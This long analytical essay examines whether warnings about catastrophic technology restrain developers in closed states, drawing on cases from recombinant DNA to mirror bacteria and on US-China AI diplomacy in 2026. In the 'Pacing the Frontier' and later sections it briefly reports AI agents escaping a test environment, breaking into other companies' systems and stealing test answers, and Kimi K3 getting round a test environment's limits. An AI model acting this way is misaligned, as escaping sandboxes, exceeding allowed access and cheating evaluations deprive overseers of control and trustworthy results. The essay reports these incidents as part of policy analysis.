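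But a warning can also make the project look more valuable, because somebody who hears that a technology could destroy a civilisation may conclude that it could also win a war. If *B* doubles to 20, the limit rises to 0.33. A developer that now puts the risk at 0.25 still expects to gain 5, as it did before the warning, so it is just as willing to proceed.

Other beliefs can cancel a warning in the same way:

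| What the developer believes | Limit on *r* | Decision at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| It would gain 10 or lose 40 | 0.20 | Stops |
| The technology is worth twice as much | 0.33 | Proceeds |
| Half of the loss would fall on somebody else | 0.33 | Proceeds |
| If it stops, a rival will take the lead, which would cost it 10 | 0.40 | Proceeds |

The rule also treats the developer as one person. In a closed state, scientists may believe the warning while the officials who pay them care mainly about the prize. The scientists may not be free to refuse the work.

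### Recombinant DNA and the Soviet Union

In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. They feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume. Soviet molecular biologists took part. The meeting recommended stricter precautions for experiments with higher estimated risk, and asked scientists not to do a few of the most dangerous ones.

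The United States issued official guidelines in 1976, and Soviet scientists drew up their own safety rules later in the decade. So the warning reached a closed state through scientists who had heard it in person and could repeat it at home.

Berg's letter and the Asilomar conference had no visible effect on the Soviet weapons programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had already urged the government to use the new genetics for weapons. The weapons agency Biopreparat dated from April 1974, three months before the letter, so the letter can't have prompted the programme. Over the following years, Soviet scientists worked on strains of plague and other bacteria that would resist antibiotics.

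The Asilomar organisers deliberately kept biological weapons off the agenda. They warned about accidents, and a weapons scientist could take every precaution against accidents and still make a weapon. Soviet officials also expected the harm to fall on an enemy (see the third row of the table).

Later experiments suggested that most recombinant DNA work was less dangerous than the scientists at Asilomar had feared, and the American government began to relax its guidelines in 1978. Scientists often cite the episode as a success for caution, but people can also use it to dismiss new warnings.

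### Nuclear winter

In 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published calculations of how smoke from burning cities would affect the climate. In their main scenario, a large nuclear war would block so much sunlight that inland temperatures would fall far below freezing for weeks or months, even in summer. They thought an attack using a small part of the existing arsenals might be enough to cause such cold if it set fire to many cities, so a country that struck first could starve even if no one retaliated.

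Soviet scientists heard the argument almost at once, and some discussed it with the Americans over a satellite link between Washington and Moscow in the autumn of 1983. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, at the Academy of Sciences' computing centre, ran their own climate model and also found severe cooling. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised the Soviet leadership, promoted the findings.

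Mikhail Gorbachev said in a 2000 interview that knowing about nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us" to act. Leaders of closed states rarely say that a scientific warning affected them, but he said this long afterwards, when he had good reason to stress his principles. The Soviet stock of warheads kept growing until about 1986. Gorbachev also had strong economic reasons to cut military spending, and the Chernobyl accident in 1986 gave him more direct experience of fallout.

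Each side had reason to suspect the other of using nuclear winter research for political purposes. American intelligence analysts reported in December 1984 that Soviet research relied heavily on American models and that Moscow was using it for propaganda. A Russian defector later claimed that the KGB had invented the idea, although the first calculations came from Western scientists. In 1986 two American climate scientists estimated that the cooling would be much milder than the 1983 paper had said, which gave sceptics another argument.

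Soviet leaders also had to give up less to accept the warning than a state does to accept a research ban. They could keep all their weapons, since the warning gave them a reason to avoid starting a war they did not want anyway.

### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 a reporter found entries in a Chinese register of medical trials showing that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, was recruiting couples to try to produce gene-edited babies. He then announced that twin girls had already been born from embryos he had edited in the hope of making the children resistant to HIV.

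Researchers around the world condemned He Jiankui's experiment, and more than 100 Chinese scientists signed a statement calling it "crazy". The authorities in Guangdong province investigated, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan.

In March 2021 China made it a crime to implant a gene-edited human embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the most serious cases. Chinese guidelines from 2003 had already forbidden such experiments but carried no criminal penalty. China's new civil code also requires research on human genes and embryos to respect health and ethics, and the science ministry issued detailed guidance on gene editing in 2024.

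Of the historical cases here, this one has the clearest sequence from alarm to binding rules in a closed state. The rules were easy to adopt because the experiment was public, Chinese scientists led much of the criticism, the government was embarrassed, and banning the practice gave up nothing of military value. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether alarm would restrain research that a government wants.

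Earlier warnings had failed to stop the experiment. In December 2015 the Chinese Academy of Sciences had helped host a summit in Washington whose organisers said it would be irresponsible to proceed until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Almost everybody in the field held back, but one person went ahead. If 20 laboratories can do an experiment and a warning has a 95 per cent chance of persuading each one not to, there is still a 64 per cent chance that at least one will do it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", because the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about the project.

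### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in a left-handed or right-handed form, but life uses only one of the two. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should unless new evidence showed it to be safe. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. It could spread through people, animals and crops in every country, including the one that made it.

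Some of the scientists who gave the warning had wanted to make mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards one and stopped. Her decision fits the rule above, because her estimate of *r* had risen and she had no reason to think the harm would fall on somebody else. Mirror cells also offered only a modest benefit, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without them and a disease that nobody can control makes a poor weapon.

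Three of the 38 worked in China, at institutes in Shenzhen, Tianjin and Shanghai. One of them, Weiwen Zhang, directs a biosafety centre at Tianjin University that had helped write an international code of conduct for biologists. Chinese researchers could therefore hear the warning from colleagues who had co-written it.

China's leading laboratory in the field has responded more guardedly. Ting Zhu, of Westlake University in Hangzhou, makes mirror versions of the machinery that cells use to copy genes and build proteins. In 2022 his team reported making mirror copies of the three RNA strands at the core of a bacterial ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. He argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror bacteria were still a distant prospect and that stopping research on mirror molecules would be a mistake. Drugs made from such molecules may last longer because the body breaks them down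 slowly.

Researchers widely agree that nobody should build a mirror cell, but they disagree about the steps towards one. A working mirror ribosome, for example, would help drug makers but would also remove one of the largest obstacles to a mirror cell. The warning came at least a decade before anyone was likely to succeed, when few careers depended on the work. That timing probably made agreement easier, but it also means that nobody has yet had to give up a mirror cell they were close to making.

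### Warnings that advertised a weapon

Some people who hear public warnings about a disaster want it to happen. In late 2001 an American journalist in Kabul obtained a computer that al-Qaeda had used. It contained an April 1999 memo about chemical and biological weapons by Ayman al-Zawahiri, then Osama bin Laden's deputy. "We only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention," he wrote, adding that the enemy kept repeating how easy they were to make.

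American officials had been giving such warnings for years. In November 1997 the defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. No one can know which warnings Zawahiri had noticed. Al-Qaeda then recruited scientists, and one of them, Yazid Sufaat, spent several months in 2001 trying to grow anthrax near Kandahar. The group is not known to have obtained a suitable strain before the American invasion ended the work.

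In the rule, mass death was part of al-Qaeda's *B*, so a higher estimate of the danger made the project more attractive, and no increase in *r* would have stopped it.

Governments can react in a similar way. Shiro Ishii, the army doctor who later ran Japan's biological weapons programme, reportedly became interested in germ weapons because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned their use, reasoning that states would not have bothered to ban a weapon that didn't work.

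Bostrom gave this kind of problem a name in a 2011 paper. An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information which may cause harm or help somebody to cause it. Among the forms he lists are:

- data hazards, where the harm comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus;
- idea hazards, where a general idea is enough, such as the idea that splitting uranium could power a bomb;
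- attention hazards, where the facts are already public and the harm comes from pointing out which of them matter.

Zawahiri's memo describes an attention hazard. The officials had revealed that their own government was afraid. They had not revealed any secret method, so removing technical details would not have helped.

A public warning does the most good when everyone able to make the dangerous thing would also be harmed by it, and the most harm when it reaches someone who would not mind the result. Terrorists still cannot make mirror bacteria, so the scientists could publish their warning early at fairly low risk. Warning about anthrax was riskier because growing it took much less skill and money.

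### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a closed test environment and broken into other companies' systems. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, where the agents stole the answers to the test they were taking. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

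A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that no company can credibly slow down alone, so the signatories wanted a way to check that every company was slowing down.

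The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit. akrolsmir's copy of the signature list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows 1,134 names on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Of the signatories that day, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 at other employers. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

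The signers were still a small part of the workforce. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an estimate, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8 per cent of employees at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind had signed by the first evening. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate.

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was too mild. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2 to 20 per cent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 per cent, and that nobody would keep a bridge open on such odds. With *B* at 10 and *L* at 40, people who accept the lower range would carry on and people who accept the higher range would stop, so wording that hides this disagreement leaves out the number that matters most. thezvi defends the vague wording because it let people who disagreed about the size of the danger sign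 the same statement.

Other critics saw a step towards international tyranny, or a way for the companies to protect their profits. mtslive, in *America First*, asks whether the United States could set the pace alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. If so, the warning would not need to persuade anyone in China for now. But Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, cites a Stanford University index in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026. With so small a lead, the American companies could not slow down for long without losing it.

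### How the warning sounded in China

Chinese officials and scientists had been talking about catastrophic risk long before July 2026. In 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the council that year that AI could cause human extinction. In 2025, Andrew Yao, one of China's most respected computer scientists, warned of "existential risks" from models that learn to deceive people. These statements come from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which collects encouraging remarks to argue for an agreement, so they are not a fair sample of Chinese opinion.

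Official documents are better evidence, because Chinese companies have to pay attention to them. The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reports that a government safety framework from September 2024 already accepted that a future AI might copy itself, obtain resources and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". Another version of the framework that September warned that AI was showing a "self-accelerating trend".

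Many people in Beijing already accepted that the danger was real, but they rejected the American call to slow down, largely because of who was making it. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay arguing that the leading companies must improve their models more slowly and asking Washington not to sell powerful chips or chip-making equipment to China. China's commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

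A person can believe AI is dangerous and still distrust someone who warns about it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, for example, called in 2025 for the two countries to work together on AI's existential risks. When she later commented on Amodei's essay, she said that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

Bayes' rule shows how much a motive can weaken a warning. Suppose a Chinese developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that automated AI research will end in disaster. An independent scientist would issue a warning with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not. This scientist's warning should raise the developer's estimate to 31 per cent, above the example's limit of 20 per cent. A rival company that would profit from the developer's restraint might warn with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not. The same warning from this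 company should raise the estimate to only 13 per cent, so the developer carries on.

A rival can make its warnings more credible by slowing its own research. If it would do so with probability 0.5 when the danger was real and only 0.1 when it was not, then seeing it slow down should raise an observer's estimate that the danger is real from about 10 per cent to 36 per cent. Chinese commentators looked for such a slowdown and thought it was missing. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) lists Anthropic's recent purchases of computing power, including more than $100 billion promised to Amazon over ten years, and notes that OpenAI had released a new leading model that month. Global Times is a state newspaper with its own motives, but it also quotes David Sacks, a former White House official, who called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by leading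 companies to get rules that protect them.

Amodei and Altman have since written that their companies slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said this was a real competitive disadvantage. If Chinese developers could confirm the slowdown, it would be a much stronger signal than an essay. But the slowdown was internal, and a foreign rival has no good way to see it.

Amodei's essay also made a lead in AI look more valuable. He wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" and that democracies must stay ahead. Two days later, President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’* (2026). A Chinese official who believed both men would raise both *r* and *B*. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that month that the most capable American models could seriously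 endanger China's critical infrastructure. He took this as a reason to strengthen China's own AI security.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that Americans were debating, and said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too. Thorbecke (2026), who quotes him in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, adds that he acknowledged a need for balance.

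Some Chinese scientists acknowledge the danger without accepting the American proposal to slow down. Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* describes a forum in Hong Kong where Gao Wen, who sits on a committee that advises the government on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount", but favoured restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals or go beyond their original design. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted to require developers to report accidents. Their position leaves room for limits on the research that "Pacing the Frontier" was about, provided the limits do not appear to slow Chinese industry.

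Even the argument that everyone would be a victim has supporters in the Chinese state press. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) cites Chinese experts who say that the winner of an AI race could not escape its dangers. The article appeared in Global Times on the day the newspaper attacked Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook".

### Have Chinese developers changed what they do?

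Changes in government rules are the easiest to document. In May 2026 China's internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, telling developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk and said that users should keep the final decision. China had already required companies to pass a safety and content review before releasing a model, though Hajdari notes that the rules do not cover changes made after release.

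The guidelines came out two months before "Pacing the Frontier", so the statement cannot have caused them. Earlier Western warnings may have contributed. Yi Zeng, who signed two of the best-known ones in 2023, now helps lead China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. But Chinese regulators also want control over AI for political reasons, and a rule that keeps an agent obedient serves that aim as well as safety.

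It is harder to tell what happens inside the companies. In December 2024 a group of leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, described this as a "surprising consensus" between developers in the two countries. In a more recent DeepSeek paper, the company's founder Liang Wenfeng and his co-authors warn that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Such statements show that the developers know about the problem, but a company can sign a promise or publish a warning without changing how it trains its models.

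Some evidence suggests that public alarm would not be enough to make Chinese laboratories more careful. Industry observers told Hajdari that many of these laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on capability instead. If the observers are right, American chip controls may be making Chinese models less safe, and the laboratories would need more chips to act on a warning.

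Outsiders might also misread what they see. Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that many in the West underestimate how far Chinese work on self-improving AI has advanced, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. A foreign analyst who searched for the American terms could miss this work and wrongly conclude that Chinese researchers were holding back.

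The most persuasive warning for Chinese developers may be the behaviour of their own models. In August 2026 Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, got round the limits of a test environment from the British AI Security Institute. That makes it harder to doubt, as Xu did, that Chinese AI is advanced enough to be dangerous. A Chinese laboratory can repeat such a test itself, without having to trust Anthropic, the British government or a newspaper. But publishing enough detail to repeat the test would also help anyone who wants to make an AI system break out, which is the kind of information hazard Bostrom described.

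## What can be done when a violation is suspected but not proved?

Suppose an intelligence agency has a list of 1,000 suspicious sites in a closed state, and 50 of them break a rule. The agency tests each site, perhaps by searching satellite images for unusual cooling equipment. The test flags 80 per cent of the sites that break the rule and 5 per cent of those that don't. It will therefore flag 40 sites that break the rule and about 48 that don't, so a flagged site has only a 46 per cent chance of being in violation.

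A second source of the same quality helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. It would confirm the suspicion at 32 of the 40 guilty sites and at only two or three of the innocent ones.

| Evidence about a site | Chance that it is a violation |
|---|---|
| It is on the list | 5% |
| One source flags it | 46% |
| One source flags it and the other clears it | 15% |
| Both flag it, but half of the first source's false alarms also fool the second | 57% |
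| Both flag it independently | 93% |

A government that waits for both sources will be more certain, but it will miss 18 of the 50 violations instead of 10. It may also think it has two sources when it has only one. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that four people had described Iraq's mobile germ-weapons laboratories. Almost all the information came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. American military intelligence had already labelled another of the four a fabricator.

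How sure a government needs to be depends on what it plans to do. If a response does harm *F* when the suspect is innocent and good *G* when the suspect is guilty, the response is worthwhile only when the chance of guilt is above *F*/(*F* + *G*). For a private question, *F* might be 1 and *G* might be 9, so the threshold would be 10 per cent. For abandoning a treaty, *F* might be 60 and *G* might be 40, so the threshold would be 60 per cent. A single warning sign that put the chance of guilt between these two thresholds would justify asking the question but not abandoning the treaty.

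### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, said in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare in South-East Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people vomit, bleed and die. The physical evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia, on which an American laboratory had found trichothecenes, poisons that certain moulds produce. The United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying the toxins to its allies, and in 1982 said that chemical and toxin attacks in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan had killed more than 10,000 people.

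The American evidence came from samples and refugees' accounts, and both turned out to be weak. British and American military laboratories tested many more samples and found no trichothecenes. An American government team went back to the refugees and found that some changed their accounts or had been repeating what others had told them. The samples and the accounts were also not fully independent, since many samples came from people who already believed they had been attacked.

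The yellow spots also contained a lot of pollen. American officials suggested that the Soviet Union had added it to help the poison reach people's lungs. But many of the grains were empty shells, as if something had digested them. Matthew Meselson, who was later wrong about the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, and the bee expert Thomas Seeley argued that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which sometimes leave the nest in large numbers and defecate together. In 1984 the two men were caught in such a shower in Thailand. Chinese scientists had given the same explanation for a yellow rain in Jiangsu province in the 1970s.

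Bees explain the spots but not the illnesses, and when Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer reviewed the evidence in 2007, they still thought some kind of chemical attack had probably taken place in Laos. The United States has never withdrawn the accusation. UN investigators might have settled the matter at the time, but they could not enter Laos or Cambodia and reached no firm conclusion in 1982. That December, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to arrange expert investigations of such reports in future. This arrangement still exists, but it covers only the use of chemical and biological weapons, so it would not help with a suspicious laboratory.

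### Proof that a government cannot publish

A government may have good evidence of a violation and still keep quiet. Publishing intelligence can help enforce a rule, but it also shows the violator how the information got out. A photograph taken inside a secret building, for instance, narrows the search for the source to people who have been there. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson named this problem the disclosure dilemma in 2019.

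Earlier work described a different danger. Even when the source is safe, proof that one state is cheating can persuade others that cheating is common. In the opening example of two rival states, each held back only if it thought the other was more than two-thirds likely to do the same. A revelation that lowered this estimate from 70 to 60 per cent would make a law-abiding state proceed.

Carnegie and Carson propose passing the intelligence in confidence to an international body, which can check it and act on it without publishing it. The IAEA played this role with North Korea. After inspectors' samples contradicted the country's official declaration in 1992, the United States gave the agency satellite images of two sites that seemed to hold hidden nuclear waste. In February 1993 the agency showed the images to its governing board in a closed session and asked to inspect the sites. North Korea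 refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Carnegie and Carson found that after the IAEA improved its protection of secrets, governments gave it more intelligence and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Better secrecy probably explains only part of these changes, because the agency also gained new inspection powers in those years and the Cold War had just ended.

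Relying on governments' intelligence lets those with the best spies choose which cases to raise. They can report their enemies, stay silent about their friends, or wait until it suits them. The United States told the IAEA about Syria's reactor only in April 2008, seven months after Israel had bombed it. Intelligence can also be wrong or forged. When the IAEA received documents in 2003 that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger, it established within a few weeks that they were fake. This is a good reason to have an independent body check the evidence, although the IAEA's finding did not stop the United States from invading Iraq.

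Confidentiality also becomes harder to keep as the penalty grows, because governments voting on sanctions will want to see the proof. No international body has this role for AI. If the United States and China created one, it would probably employ citizens of both countries, and each government would worry about what the other's citizens reported home.

### From a question to sanctions

More severe responses usually depend more on other governments, unless a state acts alone. The table gives the main rules.

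| Response | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Private question | Nobody, but the accused state can give an empty answer |
| Formal clarification | Nobody. Under the chemical convention the accused state must reply within 10 days. Under the biological one any member can call a meeting, but the meeting decides by consensus |
| Challenge inspection | Under the chemical convention, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council object. Under the 1996 nuclear test ban, which is not in force, 30 of 51 council members would have to approve |
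| Referral to the Security Council | Any member of the Biological Weapons Convention can complain. In nuclear cases, a majority of the IAEA's board decides. Action then needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto |
| Suspending one's own obligations | Nobody, if the treaty has two parties and the other has seriously broken it. The rules for larger treaties are stricter |
| Sanctions | Only the government that imposes them, or the Security Council if they are to bind every country |

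Preventive sabotage lies beyond all of these.

Questioning a country for years can work when the evidence is too big to remove. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, in a place where a 1972 treaty on missile defence forbade it. Soviet officials said for years that it was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 they admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. A laboratory or a cluster of 1,000 chips would have been moved within those six years.

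Formal clarification has worked less well in biology. Cuba called a meeting in 1997 to accuse the United States of dropping crop pests from an aircraft, and Russia called one in 2022 over American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Neither meeting produced an agreed finding. Russia then asked the Security Council to investigate its complaint, but only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Most governments thought the charge was baseless, but any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, could also veto an investigation into a well-founded complaint against it.

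Negotiators have found one way round the veto. The Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lifted earlier UN sanctions, but if any party to the deal reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to help restore the sanctions, but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which shows that even automatic penalties depend on governments being willing to enforce them.

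The dispute that ended the INF Treaty went through most of the stages in the table. The treaty banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. American officials privately asked Russia about a suspicious cruise missile in 2013 and publicly accused it of violating the treaty in 2014. They gave few details in order to protect their sources, and Russia said it did not know which missile they meant. The United States called a meeting of the treaty's own commission in 2016. In late 2017, the United States named the missile as the 9M729 and restricted trade with two Russian companies.

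Russia then admitted that the missile existed but said it could not fly 500 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launch container. American officials stayed away because they could not determine the missile's range by looking at its container. The United States suspended its obligations under the treaty in February and withdrew in August, after which both countries were free to build the missiles it had banned.

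Retaliating in kind would be worse under a safety rule than under an arms treaty. A state that answers a rival's banned missile with one of its own at least gains a weapon. If a rival's secret AI training run endangers everybody, starting another adds to the danger. Suspending cooperation on something else, such as chip sales, would penalise the violator without repeating the violation.

### The procedure in a draft AI treaty

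Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement governed by an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. A technical body would coordinate the checks. If another country refused to cooperate, it would face the usual international pressure, such as sanctions and visa bans, along with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. As a last resort, the coalition led by the United States and China would disrupt that country's AI development.

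This arrangement avoids the Security Council and could allow quick action against a smaller country. It is much less convincing when the suspect is the United States or China, because no larger power can make either one comply. If the arrangement's own council needs both countries' votes, the accused one can block any finding. The draft partly addresses this by supporting each country's own efforts to satisfy itself that others are complying. An American government that suspected China could therefore use its own intelligence without asking the council, but it would still be limited to the penalties it could impose alone.

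The draft's 16-chip limit helps make flags more reliable, since finding a larger unmonitored cluster would prove a violation. If the limit cut the false-alarm rate in the first example from 5 to 1 per cent, the chance of a violation after a single flag would rise from 46 to 81 per cent.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed within days. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list of results, says the two sides will establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a communication channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange in November.

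The American text is nearly the same. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the next exchange would occur "by November" and that the subject was "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither passage mentions inspections, limits on research or penalties. The two governments have therefore agreed to talk, but not to an AI research rule that either could accuse the other of breaking.

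The channel could still be useful for asking a private question, the mildest response. If an AI system in one country attacked computers in the other, the victim could ask whether it was an accident before deciding how to react. But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

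Some Chinese participants wanted firmer rules. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, drew on information from a person involved in the negotiations. It listed questions for the November talks on AI between China and the US, including which incidents a country must report, how quickly, and what should follow if it fails to report one. A duty to report would be a real obligation that a state could break, but it would be hard to enforce because the other side would first have to discover the incident by itself. A government might also stay silent to avoid revealing how capable its AI is.

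American plans for the dialogue were milder. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would help each country notice dangerous models of its own but would not let it examine the other's.

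Trump and Xi talked for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. It is much less clear whether their officials held the promised AI dialogue. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records Xi's call for more coordination on AI safety but no session of the dialogue. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November. Bessent had said that the summit itself would advance the dialogue, so Washington may count the leaders' conversation as the dialogue session.

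The summit did produce one new claim of agreement. Bessent said on 20 November that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In Xinhua's vaguer account, Xi said only that AI should remain under human control. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The promise would be especially hard to check, because an outsider who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether a person or a program gave the order.

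Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
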